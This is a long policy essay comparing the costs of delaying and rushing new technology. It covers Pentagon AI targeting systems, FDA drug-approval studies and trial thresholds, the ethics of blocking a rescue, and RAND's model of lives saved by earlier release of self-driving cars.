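By late 2026, the record was mixed even on speed. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations and said nothing about the projects' status. It also cites a mid-2026 survey in which no Pentagon decision-maker reported getting new software authorized for a military network in under six months.

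The Pentagon was also late on safeguards. Congress had authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a subcommittee to oversee AI, but the Pentagon missed the deadlines for setting up all three. By February, its office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

Meanwhile, the military was using AI heavily in war. In Operation Epic Fury, the 38-day campaign against Iran, commanders used Anthropic's Claude model through a targeting system called Maven. Kane and Chaudhry report that they used it to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In the latest public test of Maven's accuracy, in 2024, it identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. AI has improved so much since then that the result is a poor guide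 to how well Maven worked in 2026.

The Pentagon has also given up some speed for control over its suppliers. It labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Horowitz asks how the country benefits from losing a leading company's technology. If falling a few months behind in AI is as dangerous as Hegseth says, giving up a leading model is dangerous too. The Pentagon reduced that risk in May by raising the number of AI companies approved for its most secret networks from one to eight.

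In September, Hegseth announced another organization devoted to speed, the Autonomous Warfare Command. It was intended to address a purchasing system that lags behind technology, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026). The command was still taking shape in December, when *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the next steps.

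### Why waiting could be dangerous

Supporters of faster fielding argue that a rival gains ground while the United States waits. The opening statement at a May 2026 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) described China as "rapidly closing the gap" in AI. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the main risks in buying weapons used to be overspending and moving faster than the military services could absorb, but that falling behind is now a far greater risk.

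Wars can also end before new equipment arrives. The MRAP took 33 months to go from the Marines' request to full production, while the Iran campaign lasted 38 days. In a war that short, if officials wait until casualties prove the need for a system, as they did in Iraq, it will arrive too late to help.

When a truck program runs late, troops lose those months of benefit only once. But AI companies replace their models every few months, so if the Pentagon tests each new model for six months, its troops will always be six months behind and will fight any war with an older model than they could have had. Hegseth's memo makes this point when it objects to models that are "months or years old".

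Finally, systems improve through use. The memo calls for operators to try AI tools in the field, report problems within days and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Hegseth has offered to buy "the 85% solution" and improve it with the maker, according to Inside Defense's *Hegseth warns defense companies to get on board with major acquisition transformation*. Gates similarly wanted "75 percent solutions" in months. Software suits this approach better than trucks do. Mechanics had to fit a new suspension to MRAPs one at a time, but a software update, including a faulty one, can reach every unit in a day.

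### The critics' reply

Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the barriers the Pentagon removed were long overdue for removal. They also want faster security accreditation, which checks whether a program endangers the network it runs on. That process can take 12 to 18 months, by which time the reviewed version is often obsolete. But they want to keep a separate check on whether the system does what its maker claims. If the Pentagon has too few people able to run that check, waiving approvals won't fix the shortage.

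They also argue that operators stop using tools they have learned not to trust, so a model that fails unpredictably may go unused however quickly it arrives. Testing can also be quick. In December 2025, GAO urged the Pentagon to involve testers early, test in repeated rounds and keep collecting users' reactions. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations.

A system improves through use only if its users find out when it is wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarize a regulation can check the regulation. But after an air strike, nobody may ever find out whether the software identified the building correctly. According to Kane and Chaudhry, no one can say how many of Maven's identifications during the Iran campaign were correct. If so, Maven's developers could learn much less from the campaign than its 13,000 strikes would suggest.

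Users can also trust a system too much, as Patriot crews did in 2003. Kane and Chaudhry cite an investigation by +972 Magazine into Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers estimated that it was wrong 10 percent of the time, which would be about 3,700 people, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account.

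Critics' claims about deaths need the same proof as the Pentagon's. An American strike on an Iranian school killed 156 people, including 120 children. Kane and Chaudhry write that the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and unconnected databases, and they do not blame a rush to use AI. Better data sharing, which Hegseth's memo also orders, might have helped prevent the strike.

### Deaths in a war that may not come

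When the Marines asked for MRAPs, the bombs were already killing Americans and the trucks were a proven remedy. For military AI, the deaths depend on whether a war comes, what the rival has fielded by then and whether the system works. A rough formula is

expected deaths from delay ≈ *p* × *D* × *e*,

where *p* is the chance that a war starts during the delay, *D* is the number of Americans who would die in it without the system, and *e* is the fraction of those deaths the system would prevent.

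In an invented example, there is a 1 percent chance of war during a six-month delay in fielding an AI system. The war would kill 10,000 Americans without the system, which would prevent 5 percent of those deaths, so the expected loss from the delay is five lives. The loss rises to 100 lives if the chance of war is 5 percent and the system prevents 20 percent of the deaths, and falls to a tenth of a life if those figures are 0.1 percent and 1 percent. The highest result is a thousand times the lowest, while the highest estimate of deaths from the MRAP delay was less than 20 times the lowest.

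Whether delay leads to more deaths or fewer can also depend on how the rival responds. Suppose that having the system six months sooner makes the rival less likely to attack, lowering the chance of war by a tenth of a percentage point. That would save ten expected lives, twice as many as the system would save in combat in the first example. But if the rival fears falling behind and decides to attack while it still can, the chance of war could rise by the same amount, adding ten expected deaths. The rival could also field its own AI faster, which would cancel the advantage. Iraqi insurgents adapted to American armor too, but American forces could examine the bombs they built, whereas no test range can show how a government will react to a weapon.

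Estimating the casualties caused by fielding military AI slowly requires a scenario that specifies who is fighting, when, with what, and what the AI system does. The Pentagon's public documents describe a race with rivals but don't provide such a scenario.

Some decisions, however, do not depend on the chance of war, because their gains and losses all occur in wartime. Suppose officials must always choose between the newest model and an older one that testers have spent six months checking. In a war that would kill 10,000 Americans, the newest model would prevent 6 percent of the deaths and the older one 5 percent, a difference of 100 lives. The newest model also has a 10 percent chance of a serious fault that would kill 2,000 people in that war, and testing would catch such a fault 80 percent of the time. Testing then saves an expected 160 lives, so the older model is better. If the chance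 of a fault is 5 percent, testing saves only 80, and the newest model is better. The decision depends on how much better the newest model is and how likely it is to have a fault. Officials learn both mainly from testing, so with fewer testers they are less able to tell when speed is worth the risk.

The formula counts only American deaths. A faulty MRAP mainly endangered its own crew, who were also in danger while they waited for it. Mistakes by targeting software may kill civilians who had nothing to gain from its early release. The software could also spare civilians by making strikes more precise, as the White House hopes. A full account would have to include both the civilian deaths it causes and those it prevents.

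### Military uses closest to the MRAP

Some military uses of AI are much closer to the conditions in Iraq, because the danger already exists and testers can check the remedy without a war.

| Use | Is the danger present now? | How can people tell whether it works? | Who is most at risk from an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRAP in 2005 | Yes | Blast tests and decades of use | The crew |
| Stopping small drones | Yes | Flying drones at it | Defended troops and nearby aircraft |
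| Predicting aircraft part failures | Yes | Checking it against past repairs and accidents | Aircrews |
| Choosing targets | Only in wartime | Checking strikes afterward, often with poor evidence | Civilians and friendly troops |
| Planning a war with a major rival | Only if war comes | Simulations | Troops and civilians on both sides |

Counter-drone defense, which often relies on software to detect and track targets, is probably the best match. In November 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to record as a "risk of inaction" any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Such a record would have shown that nobody was working on the Marines' MRAP request for nine months in 2005 and 2006.

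Vincent's account of the order gives no figures for casualties or for how well the weapons work. The drone flights over American bases have mainly raised fears of spying, so faster approval there might save few lives. In war zones, commanders could count the casualties from drone attacks on troops, as they did with roadside bombs. To compare the harm from waiting with the harm from moving too fast, the Pentagon would also need to record the drones these weapons miss and any friendly or civilian aircraft they hit.

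## Deaths from waiting and deaths from unsafe approval: the case of medicines

Researchers have tried for more than 50 years to count the people who die waiting for a medicine and the people harmed by a bad one. Most of their work concerns the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. The studies make a good case for the faster reviews that Congress required in 1992, and for accepting weaker evidence when a disease is nearly always fatal. They do not establish the stronger claim in *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) that the agency "kills and harms, on net".

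### Victims people can see

The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) that the FDA has an incentive to delay. If it approves a bad drug, reporters can find some of the victims and write about how the agency failed them. People who die for lack of a good drug are in what he calls an "invisible graveyard". Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, also concluded that the FDA gives too much weight to harm from acting compared with harm from failing to act, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse.

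Congress has added to the pressure. FDA Commissioner Schmidt said in the 1970s that Congress had held too many hearings to count criticizing the approval of a drug, but that the agency could not find one about a failure to approve. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* quoted him in 1977 in a history of the dispute.

In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, Sam Kazman asks: if a drug the FDA approves today will start saving lives tomorrow, how many people died yesterday waiting for it? The question is fair, but it applies only to drugs that turned out well. To judge the whole review process, we would also have to ask how many people each rejected drug would have killed.

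The sedative thalidomide is the standard example of a drug worth stopping. It caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, whose mothers took it while pregnant. It never went on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, judged the evidence for its safety inadequate. Still, American doctors received about 2.5 million tablets for "experimental" use, which then had almost no legal supervision. About 20,000 patients took them, and ten babies had deformities as a result, Seidman reported. Patients lost little from Kelsey's caution, since doctors had other sedatives.

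The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. David Graham, a safety researcher at the FDA, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Nobody can tell which cases it caused, because many people who take painkillers for arthritis would have had heart attacks anyway. Thalidomide's victims were easier to identify because the deformities it caused are otherwise very rare. The number of people Vioxx harmed has to be estimated statistically, as does the number who die waiting for a drug.

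It is also unclear that a longer review would have helped. A trial published in 2000 had already found several times as many heart attacks with Vioxx as with an older painkiller. As with the Patriot missile system, acting on a known result would probably have prevented most of the harm.

People waiting for drugs can also draw public attention. In October 1988, AIDS patients and their supporters protested outside FDA headquarters to demand faster access to drugs.

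### The drug lag

In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress required companies to prove in controlled trials that a drug works. Until then, they had needed only to show that it was safe, and they could sell it unless the FDA objected within 60 days. Applications grew much longer. Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a drug in 1958 and more than 72,000 for the anesthetic ketamine in 1968, according to Seidman. Approvals of innovative new drugs fell from about 50 a year in the late 1950s to 17 a year in the late 1960s, according to the Cato Institute, and critics began to speak of a "drug lag".

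In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the first serious comparison of the law's costs and benefits. He reasoned that if doctors before 1962 had been wasting money on useless new drugs, demand would have dropped as they learned that the drugs did not work. Peltzman compared demand shortly after each drug's introduction with demand four years later and found little difference. He concluded that the law had little waste to prevent, and valued the savings at about $100 million a year. He estimated the annual losses at $300 million to $400 million from the loss of new drugs and of information about them, plus $50 million from weaker competition. This left a net loss of $250 million to $350 million a year.

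Those figures are sums of money, not deaths. Peltzman thought the law had most likely neither made drugs much safer nor held back any extraordinary advance so far. He suspected that Americans would be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide disaster in return for getting major advances sooner. But anyone who cites his study as proof that the FDA kills people is claiming more than he found.

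Critics attacked Peltzman's study at Senate hearings in 1973. Senator Gaylord Nelson objected that popularity does not prove a drug works, and cited a drug that doctors prescribed often although most experts thought they should rarely use it. The FDA said that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years, which would mean that the drugs no longer being introduced were mostly unimportant. Peltzman later replied that the agency's idea of "important" was subjective, and that an unpublished version of its list did show a decline in important drugs.

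William Wardell, a pharmacologist, judged the drugs by medical evidence instead of sales. He listed those introduced in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971 and reviewed what doctors knew about the uses and dangers of most of them. He found that British patients had gained from getting effective drugs sooner and had suffered only a little more from side effects. Wardell still wanted regulation, but he wanted the FDA to release drugs earlier and monitor them more closely in use, much as the Pentagon later did with MRAPs.

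Beta-blockers, which slow the heart, became the best-known example of the lag. American doctors had only propranolol, which was unsafe for many patients with asthma or heart failure. British doctors could give some of those patients practolol or oxprenolol. But practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. Americans who would have taken practolol escaped that danger, although some may have died for lack of a suitable drug. The case that waiting did harm is stronger for oxprenolol.

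The FDA at first denied that there was a lag. One of its officials told Nelson that he knew of no drug sold only abroad that was "known to be safe and effective" and had no American alternative. Seidman pointed out that this was almost true by definition, because the FDA considered a drug safe and effective only if the evidence was good enough for approval.

FDA staff told Seidman that the agency had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972 because one official, who distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs, could block them. The agency began removing such bottlenecks, and in 1974 Wardell told senators that it had improved markedly. As with the Marines' request for MRAPs, much of the delay came from how an office handled its paperwork and could be fixed without weakening the tests.

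### Faster reviews after 1992

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to meet deadlines. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues found that approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. They credited the law with about two-thirds of the drop, or nearly seven months.

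Philipson and Sun estimated that the faster reviews were worth $18 billion to $31 billion in social surplus, which combines companies' profits with the value patients get beyond what they pay. They put the cost in reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. The lowest estimate of the benefit exceeds the highest estimate of the cost by only $1.4 billion. In an earlier study, Philipson and other economists estimated that faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 life-years and lost at most about 56,000.

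The safety figure is a maximum because it includes all the harm done by drugs that companies submitted under the new law and later withdrew, even though some of those drugs would have passed a slower review too. The benefit is less certain because Philipson and Sun, like Peltzman, inferred a drug's value largely from its sales, and a harmful drug can sell very well, as Vioxx did.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard professor, suspected that reviewers rushed some decisions to meet the deadlines, and he looked for resulting harm. Of the 88 drugs that the FDA approved close to a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15 percent later had severe safety problems, meaning a withdrawal or a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. The rate for the other 226 drugs was 5 percent, according to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*. Vioxx was among the drugs approved close to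 a deadline, according to *News Briefs*.

These are Carpenter's corrected figures. The FDA had found mistakes in the original study, and he replied that the agency's own records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, found clear errors in the data for a 2012 follow-up and said that study had left out obvious alternative explanations. For example, reviewers may take until the deadline because a drug already worries them, and such a drug would be more likely to cause problems later however long the review took.

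The percentages amount to severe problems in about 13 drugs approved near the deadlines and 11 others. If the deadline drugs had been as safe as the rest, about nine fewer would have had severe problems over the 13 years. A warning can let doctors keep using a valuable drug more safely, so the number of drugs with severe problems is not a count of deaths.

Even if Carpenter is right, faster reviews may have saved more people than they harmed. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* makes the general argument that a reform that leads to hundreds of deaths from bad drugs is still worthwhile if good drugs save thousands. Carpenter's result still suggests that the FDA should hire more reviewers or allow short extensions, neither of which would mean returning to two-year reviews.

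### Approving first and confirming later

Since 1992, the FDA has also been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign that the drug is likely to help, such as a shrinking tumor. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. This is medicine's closest equivalent to testing the MRAP while troops were driving it.

Many of these drugs are never shown to help patients. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (*JAMA*, 2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, trials had confirmed a benefit to patients for 20 of them, or 43 percent. Some of the others may still work. But delaying a drug that doesn't work causes no deaths, so if only 43 percent of delayed drugs work, an estimate of deaths from delay that assumes they all do will be more than double the true number.

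In 2025, accelerated approval was at the center of a dispute over Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease that destroys the muscles. The FDA had granted accelerated approval the year before for patients who could no longer walk, although the main trial, in boys who could walk, had missed its primary goal. Two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure after treatment. The FDA asked the maker, Sarepta, to suspend shipments, and in November 2025 it limited the drug to patients who can still walk. Because patients had almost no other options, whether the approval was a mistake depends on how much the treatment slows the disease as well as on the two deaths. The FDA had not required Sarepta to prove that benefit before approval.

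### How strict should the test be?

In a clinical trial, some patients take the new drug while others take a placebo or an existing treatment. A useless drug can look effective by luck, but the conventional threshold for success is strict enough that only 2.5 percent of useless drugs would pass. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, found that the threshold that would do the least harm overall depends on the disease.

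An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), with the same title, shows the calculation in detail. It assumes that half of all drugs entering the trial work, and adds up the harm in each case:

expected harm = ½ × (*N* × *c*₁ × *α* + *n* × *c*₁) + ½ × (*N* × *c*₂ × *β* + *n* × *γ* × *N* × *c*₂).

The first bracket covers useless drugs. *N* is the number of people with the disease, *α* is the chance that a useless drug passes, and *c*₁ is the harm its side effects do to each patient. The *n* patients who take it during the trial suffer that harm too. The second bracket covers drugs that work. Here *β* is the chance that the trial wrongly rejects the drug, and *c*₂ is the harm each patient suffers without it. The last term is the harm from delay. Montazerhodjat and Lo set *γ* at 0.00004, so the wait for a trial with 1,000 patients in each group removes 4 percent of the benefit.

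Both kinds of harm are measured on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). Montazerhodjat and Lo set *c*₁ at 0.07 for every drug, using national data on the side effects of medical treatment. They set *c*₂ to the severity of the disease under current treatment, based on the deaths and disability it causes. They then found the threshold and trial size that together minimize the expected harm.

| Disease | Severity (*c*₂) | Patients in each group | Best false-positive rate |
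|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The conventional 2.5 percent threshold was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases examined and too lax for the other five. The 2019 version gives similar ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

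To see why such a loose test could make sense, suppose companies test 100 drugs for pancreatic cancer and half of them work. A conventional trial with a 90 percent chance of detecting a good drug would pass 45 good drugs and about one useless one. The looser test would pass 49 good drugs and 14 useless ones. The four extra good drugs outweigh the 13 extra useless ones here because rejecting a good drug does about ten times as much harm as approving a useless one (0.71 against 0.07).

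For milder diseases, the finding that 2.5 percent is too lax depends on running larger trials. A conventional trial with a 90 percent chance of recognizing a good drug needs 1,345 patients in each group, compared with 2,414 in the best trial for prostate cancer. If the trial stayed at 1,345, the same formulas would put the best threshold for prostate cancer at about 4.2 percent, which is looser than the conventional 2.5 percent. So the calculation doesn't support making today's trials for milder diseases harder to pass without also making them larger.

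The result for deadly diseases depends on an assumption that favors speed. Montazerhodjat and Lo count the whole burden of the disease as the cost of rejecting a good drug, as if the drug would have cured everyone, which few cancer drugs do. If an effective drug removed half the burden of pancreatic cancer, their formulas would give a best threshold of about 13 percent. If it removed a tenth, they would give about 3.6 percent, not far from the conventional threshold.

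The best false-positive rate also depends on the assumption that half of the drugs work. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if 60 percent did, the best rate for pancreatic cancer would rise from 27.9 to 51.2 percent, so more than half of useless drugs would pass. If only 20 percent worked, the rate would fall to about 14 percent for a trial of the same size.

A looser threshold could also change which drugs companies choose to test. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) conservatively puts the cost of the final stage of trials at $50 million. At a false-positive rate of 2.5 percent, a company that knew its drug was useless could expect to profit from testing it only if approval was worth more than $2 billion. At 27.9 percent, approval would have to be worth only about $180 million. More companies would then test weak drugs, and fewer than half of the drugs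 in trials might work. *Towards More Flexible False Positive Control in Phase III Randomized Clinical Trials* (2019) also cautions that companies may respond to a flexible rule by changing the mix of drugs they test. Lawsuits, damaged reputations and insurers who refuse to pay would discourage some companies from testing weak drugs. The 2023 paper also found one case in which the FDA should loosen its standard.

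The FDA is less rigid than the 2.5 percent convention makes it look. The UCLA Anderson Review describes how the agency already accepts a higher risk of failure in drugs for patients who have few treatments left.

In January 2026, the FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which can combine new results with earlier evidence about a drug. Mukherjee (2026), in *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*, calls the guidance the first comprehensive framework for basing a drug trial's main conclusions on such methods. But the first design the guidance proposes is calibrated to a false-positive rate, which *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) finds somewhat disappointing. A company can therefore use the new methods and still be held to the FDA's conventional limit on how often ineffective drugs pass trials, however deadly the disease.

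### Killing, letting die and blocking a rescue

Even a perfect count of the deaths from delay would not show that a regulator had killed anyone. Three versions of a drowning illustrate the difference between a death from delay and a killing.

- Doing harm: someone pushes a man who can't swim off a pier, and he drowns.
- Allowing harm: the man falls in by accident, and a passerby who is holding a rope walks on.
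- Blocking a rescue: the man falls in, a fisherman starts rowing toward him, and someone on the pier drags the boat back.

Most people would judge the person who drags the boat back far more harshly than the passerby, and perhaps as harshly as the one who pushes, because the man would have lived if that person had not stepped in.

A regulator who forbids a drug that a company wants to sell and a patient wants to take is blocking a rescue. The FDA's critics are right that this is more serious than failing to help. But the person on the pier had no reason to stop the boat, while a regulator usually has a reason to hold back a drug. A better comparison is a harbor official who keeps every boat ashore until it has been checked for leaks, because some would sink and drown their passengers. If the check takes five minutes and the official spends an hour on it, the official is to blame for the deaths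 caused by the extra 55 minutes. People also die because of the five-minute wait, but the rule that requires it may save more lives than are lost.

Many of the losses that Peltzman counted came from drugs that companies never developed. The 1962 law had made testing so expensive that the companies spent their money on something else. These losses are less directly comparable to blocking a treatment, because no drug was on its way to patients.

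When the FDA approves a harmful drug, it only permits the company to make it and doctors to prescribe it. If doing harm is worse than allowing it, approving a harmful drug seems less serious than forbidding a good one. But patients take the drug partly because the FDA has vouched for it, so the agency shares the blame, just as an official who certifies a leaky boat shares the blame when it sinks. A drug regulator therefore has no clear reason to give a death from early release more weight than a death from delay, and the fifth premise of the cost-of-delay argument holds up fairly well in this case.

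The Marine Corps' failure to buy MRAPs in 2005 looks more like the passerby with the rope, since no law kept the trucks from the troops. But a passerby has no special duty to a stranger, whereas the Corps had ordered its Marines into danger, and they could not leave or buy their own trucks. It is as if the passerby had sent the man into the water and had the only rope. That makes the failure much worse than an ordinary failure to help, although it was still not killing.

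Some blocking happened inside the Corps too, because the stalled request stopped buyers who were already planning a purchase. Nobody seems to have intended this, which is a reason to blame the staff for neglect rather than for deliberately stopping a rescue.

### Consent

The best argument for letting some patients have a drug early is that they can agree to the risk. Someone with a few months to live might reasonably choose a drug that has an even chance of being useless. Seidman quotes Wardell and his colleague Louis Lasagna, who wanted doctors to make such decisions with their patients instead of one agency deciding for everyone.

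But consent means little without information. Patients rely on doctors, who rely heavily on what the drug's maker tells them. Seidman reported that companies generally made bolder claims and gave fewer warnings in Latin America, where regulation was looser, than in the United States. Patients who took Vioxx in 1999 could not have agreed to its heart attack risk, because the company had not yet measured it. The trials that delay a drug also produce the facts patients need to decide whether to take it.

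In the thalidomide case, doctors had no legal duty to tell their patients that the tablets were experimental, and the babies could not consent. Early access can also affect future patients, because if people can get a drug without joining a trial, fewer will risk receiving a placebo, and it takes longer to learn whether the drug works. That is a reason to limit early access to patients who are too ill to wait or cannot join a trial, for whom consent also matters most.

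Soldiers have much less say in the risks they take. A Marine in Iraq could not refuse a Humvee and wait for an MRAP, or turn down an MRAP because it might roll over. Commanders could not excuse a late or faulty truck by saying that Marines had consented to the risk, so they had a stronger duty to compare the dangers of delay with those of a faulty truck.

### Andreessen's charge of murder

In October 2023, the technology investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto arguing that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths. He wrote that deaths are "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented them but people stopped it from existing (Fortune, 2023). He was thinking partly of medicine, which he considered "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together, according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). A critical column in Fortune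 the next day asked about the equally theoretical lives that AI could end.

Andreessen's charge of murder covers acts that are morally very different. A government that bans a diagnostic program shown in trials to save lives is blocking a rescue, and it needs a very good reason. A company that pauses work on its own model is at most withholding help. A legislature that slows AI because it fears the technology will kill people is acting like the harbor official. It may be wrong about the danger, and people may die because of its mistake, but it isn't committing murder, because murder means killing someone unlawfully and on purpose.

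An AI system that nobody has built is also harder to judge than a drug awaiting approval. A trial can show what the drug does, but nobody can test an unbuilt system, so any claim about how many people it would have saved rests on a forecast.

If officials who cause deaths by being too cautious are murderers, then officials who cause them by being too hasty, such as those who approved Vioxx, would be murderers too.

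## Self-driving cars: estimating the deaths from waiting for a safer system

The harm from delay is easier to estimate for self-driving cars than for most AI systems. Police count road deaths, the cars use the same streets as human drivers, and companies must report crashes to federal regulators, so faults or benefits can show up within months. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a nonprofit research organization, published *The Enemy of Good*, the first detailed model of how many people might die while a country waits for a safer version of an AI system.

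A study quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) compared letting companies sell self-driving cars that were just 10 percent safer than the average human driver with making them wait until the cars were 75 or 90 percent safer. In the long run, earlier release saved more lives in every case tested, and in many cases the difference was more than half a million lives.

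By 2026, the leading company's cars were far safer than that 10 percent minimum, but they made up only a tiny share of traffic. In the model, by contrast, early release meant mediocre cars that spread widely and then improved.

### RAND's 500 futures

The model's results depend mostly on assumptions that its users supply. As Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, users choose how fast total driving grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, when self-driving cars arrive and how widely people adopt them. They also choose how safe self-driving cars are at first and later, whether these cars lead people to travel more, and whether companies can upgrade the ones already on the road. The model then calculates yearly deaths with and without self-driving cars.

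Each of the roughly 500 scenarios is therefore a set of assumptions rather than a piece of evidence. Their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on one particular guess, but the real future could still fall outside the range that Kalra and Groves tried.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios in detail. In the first, Americans can buy a car in 2020 that is 10 percent safer than a human driver, and by 2035 the cars are about 90 percent safer. In the second, regulators wait for cars that are 90 percent safer, which arrive in 2040. People adopt these cars faster because they are safer from the start.

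The same article discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of a company developing self-driving vehicles and had worked on Google's driverless car project. RAND said neither the spouse nor the companies influenced the report. The central calculation is simple enough to check independently.

### Where the lives come from

Suppose that 40,000 people would die on American roads every year without self-driving cars, and that adoption and safety both rise in a straight line. Then

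lives saved in a year = 40,000 × share of miles the cars drive × reduction in deaths per mile.

In 2030, for example, the early cars drive 20 percent of miles and are 63 percent safer, so they save about 5,100 lives. The totals through 2070 are lower than RAND's, mainly because RAND assumes that driving increases, but the ratio between the two policies is almost the same.

| | Release in 2020 | Release in 2040 |
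|---|---|---|
| Safer than a human driver at release | 10% | 90% |
| Year the cars become 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Year they drive 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070, RAND | 1,100,000 | 580,000 |
| Lives saved by 2070, simple version | 840,000 | 432,000 |

In the simple version, early release saves 408,000 more lives. Only 120,000 of these are saved before 2040, while the stricter policy is keeping self-driving cars off the road. The other 288,000 are saved later, because by 2040 the cars released early already drive 40 percent of miles, while those released late are starting from zero. The mediocre cars of the early 2020s save fewer than 3,000 people in their first five years, so their main value is that they start slowly replacing the country's cars.

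### Learning on the road

RAND's argument for early release also depends on learning through use. Self-driving software improves with experience of different roads and weather, so a large fleet should improve faster than a few test cars. RAND said big safety gains might be slow and difficult to achieve before deployment. In the two scenarios, the cars take 15 years to become 90 percent safer if people are using them and 20 years if they are not.

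The next table changes that premise and two others in the simple version.

| Change | Lives saved, early release | Lives saved, waiting | Advantage of early release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 840,000 | 432,000 | 408,000 |
| Use does not speed up learning; 90% safer in 2040 either way | 821,000 | 432,000 | 389,000 |
| Simulation makes the cars 90% safer by 2035 either way | 840,000 | 576,000 | 264,000 |
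| Simulation makes the cars 90% safer by 2025 either way | 861,000 | 864,000 | −3,000 |
| After three years, a backlash bans the cars until 2043 | 351,000 | 432,000 | −81,000 |
| The cars are 20% more dangerous than humans at release | 831,000 | 432,000 | 399,000 |

Slower learning after release barely changes the result, because the early cars would still be released 20 years sooner. Faster learning before release matters much more. If engineers could make the cars 90 percent safer in five years using simulators and test tracks, waiting would last only five years and cause almost no extra deaths. The result therefore depends mainly on the assumption that a good car takes decades to develop without public use.

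Even in the five-year case, waiting saves more lives only because RAND assumes people would adopt a nearly perfect car in 30 years instead of 40. If adoption took 40 years under both policies, early release would save 141,000 more lives than waiting. A car that is safer than the drivers it replaces saves more lives the more it is driven, as long as releasing it does not slow later adoption or improvement.

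### Backlash and hidden faults

Kalra warned that a crash by even a relatively safe car could set off a backlash that halted the industry, and that this might lead to more deaths than anything else. In the simple version, early release is worse than waiting if the public turns against the cars after three years and keeps them off the road until 2043. If such a backlash could happen only after an early release, its probability would have to exceed 83 percent for waiting to be the better policy.

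Backlashes have so far ended individual programs but not the whole industry. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. According to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), those two crashes were enough to shut down both companies' programs. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, kept expanding.

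The table's last row covers a car that is less safe than its maker believes. These cars cause only about 200 extra deaths before they become safer than humans, almost three years after release, because few of them are on the road at that stage and they are improving. If they stayed 20 percent more dangerous for ten years, they would cause 8,000 extra deaths.

Regulators would probably notice well before then. In the first year, the cars would drive about 1 percent of American miles. Human drivers would cause about 400 deaths over the same distance, so 480 deaths with the self-driving cars would be hard to explain as bad luck. This protection requires companies to report accurately and regulators to be willing to act on the reports, conditions the Army did not have when the M16 began jamming.

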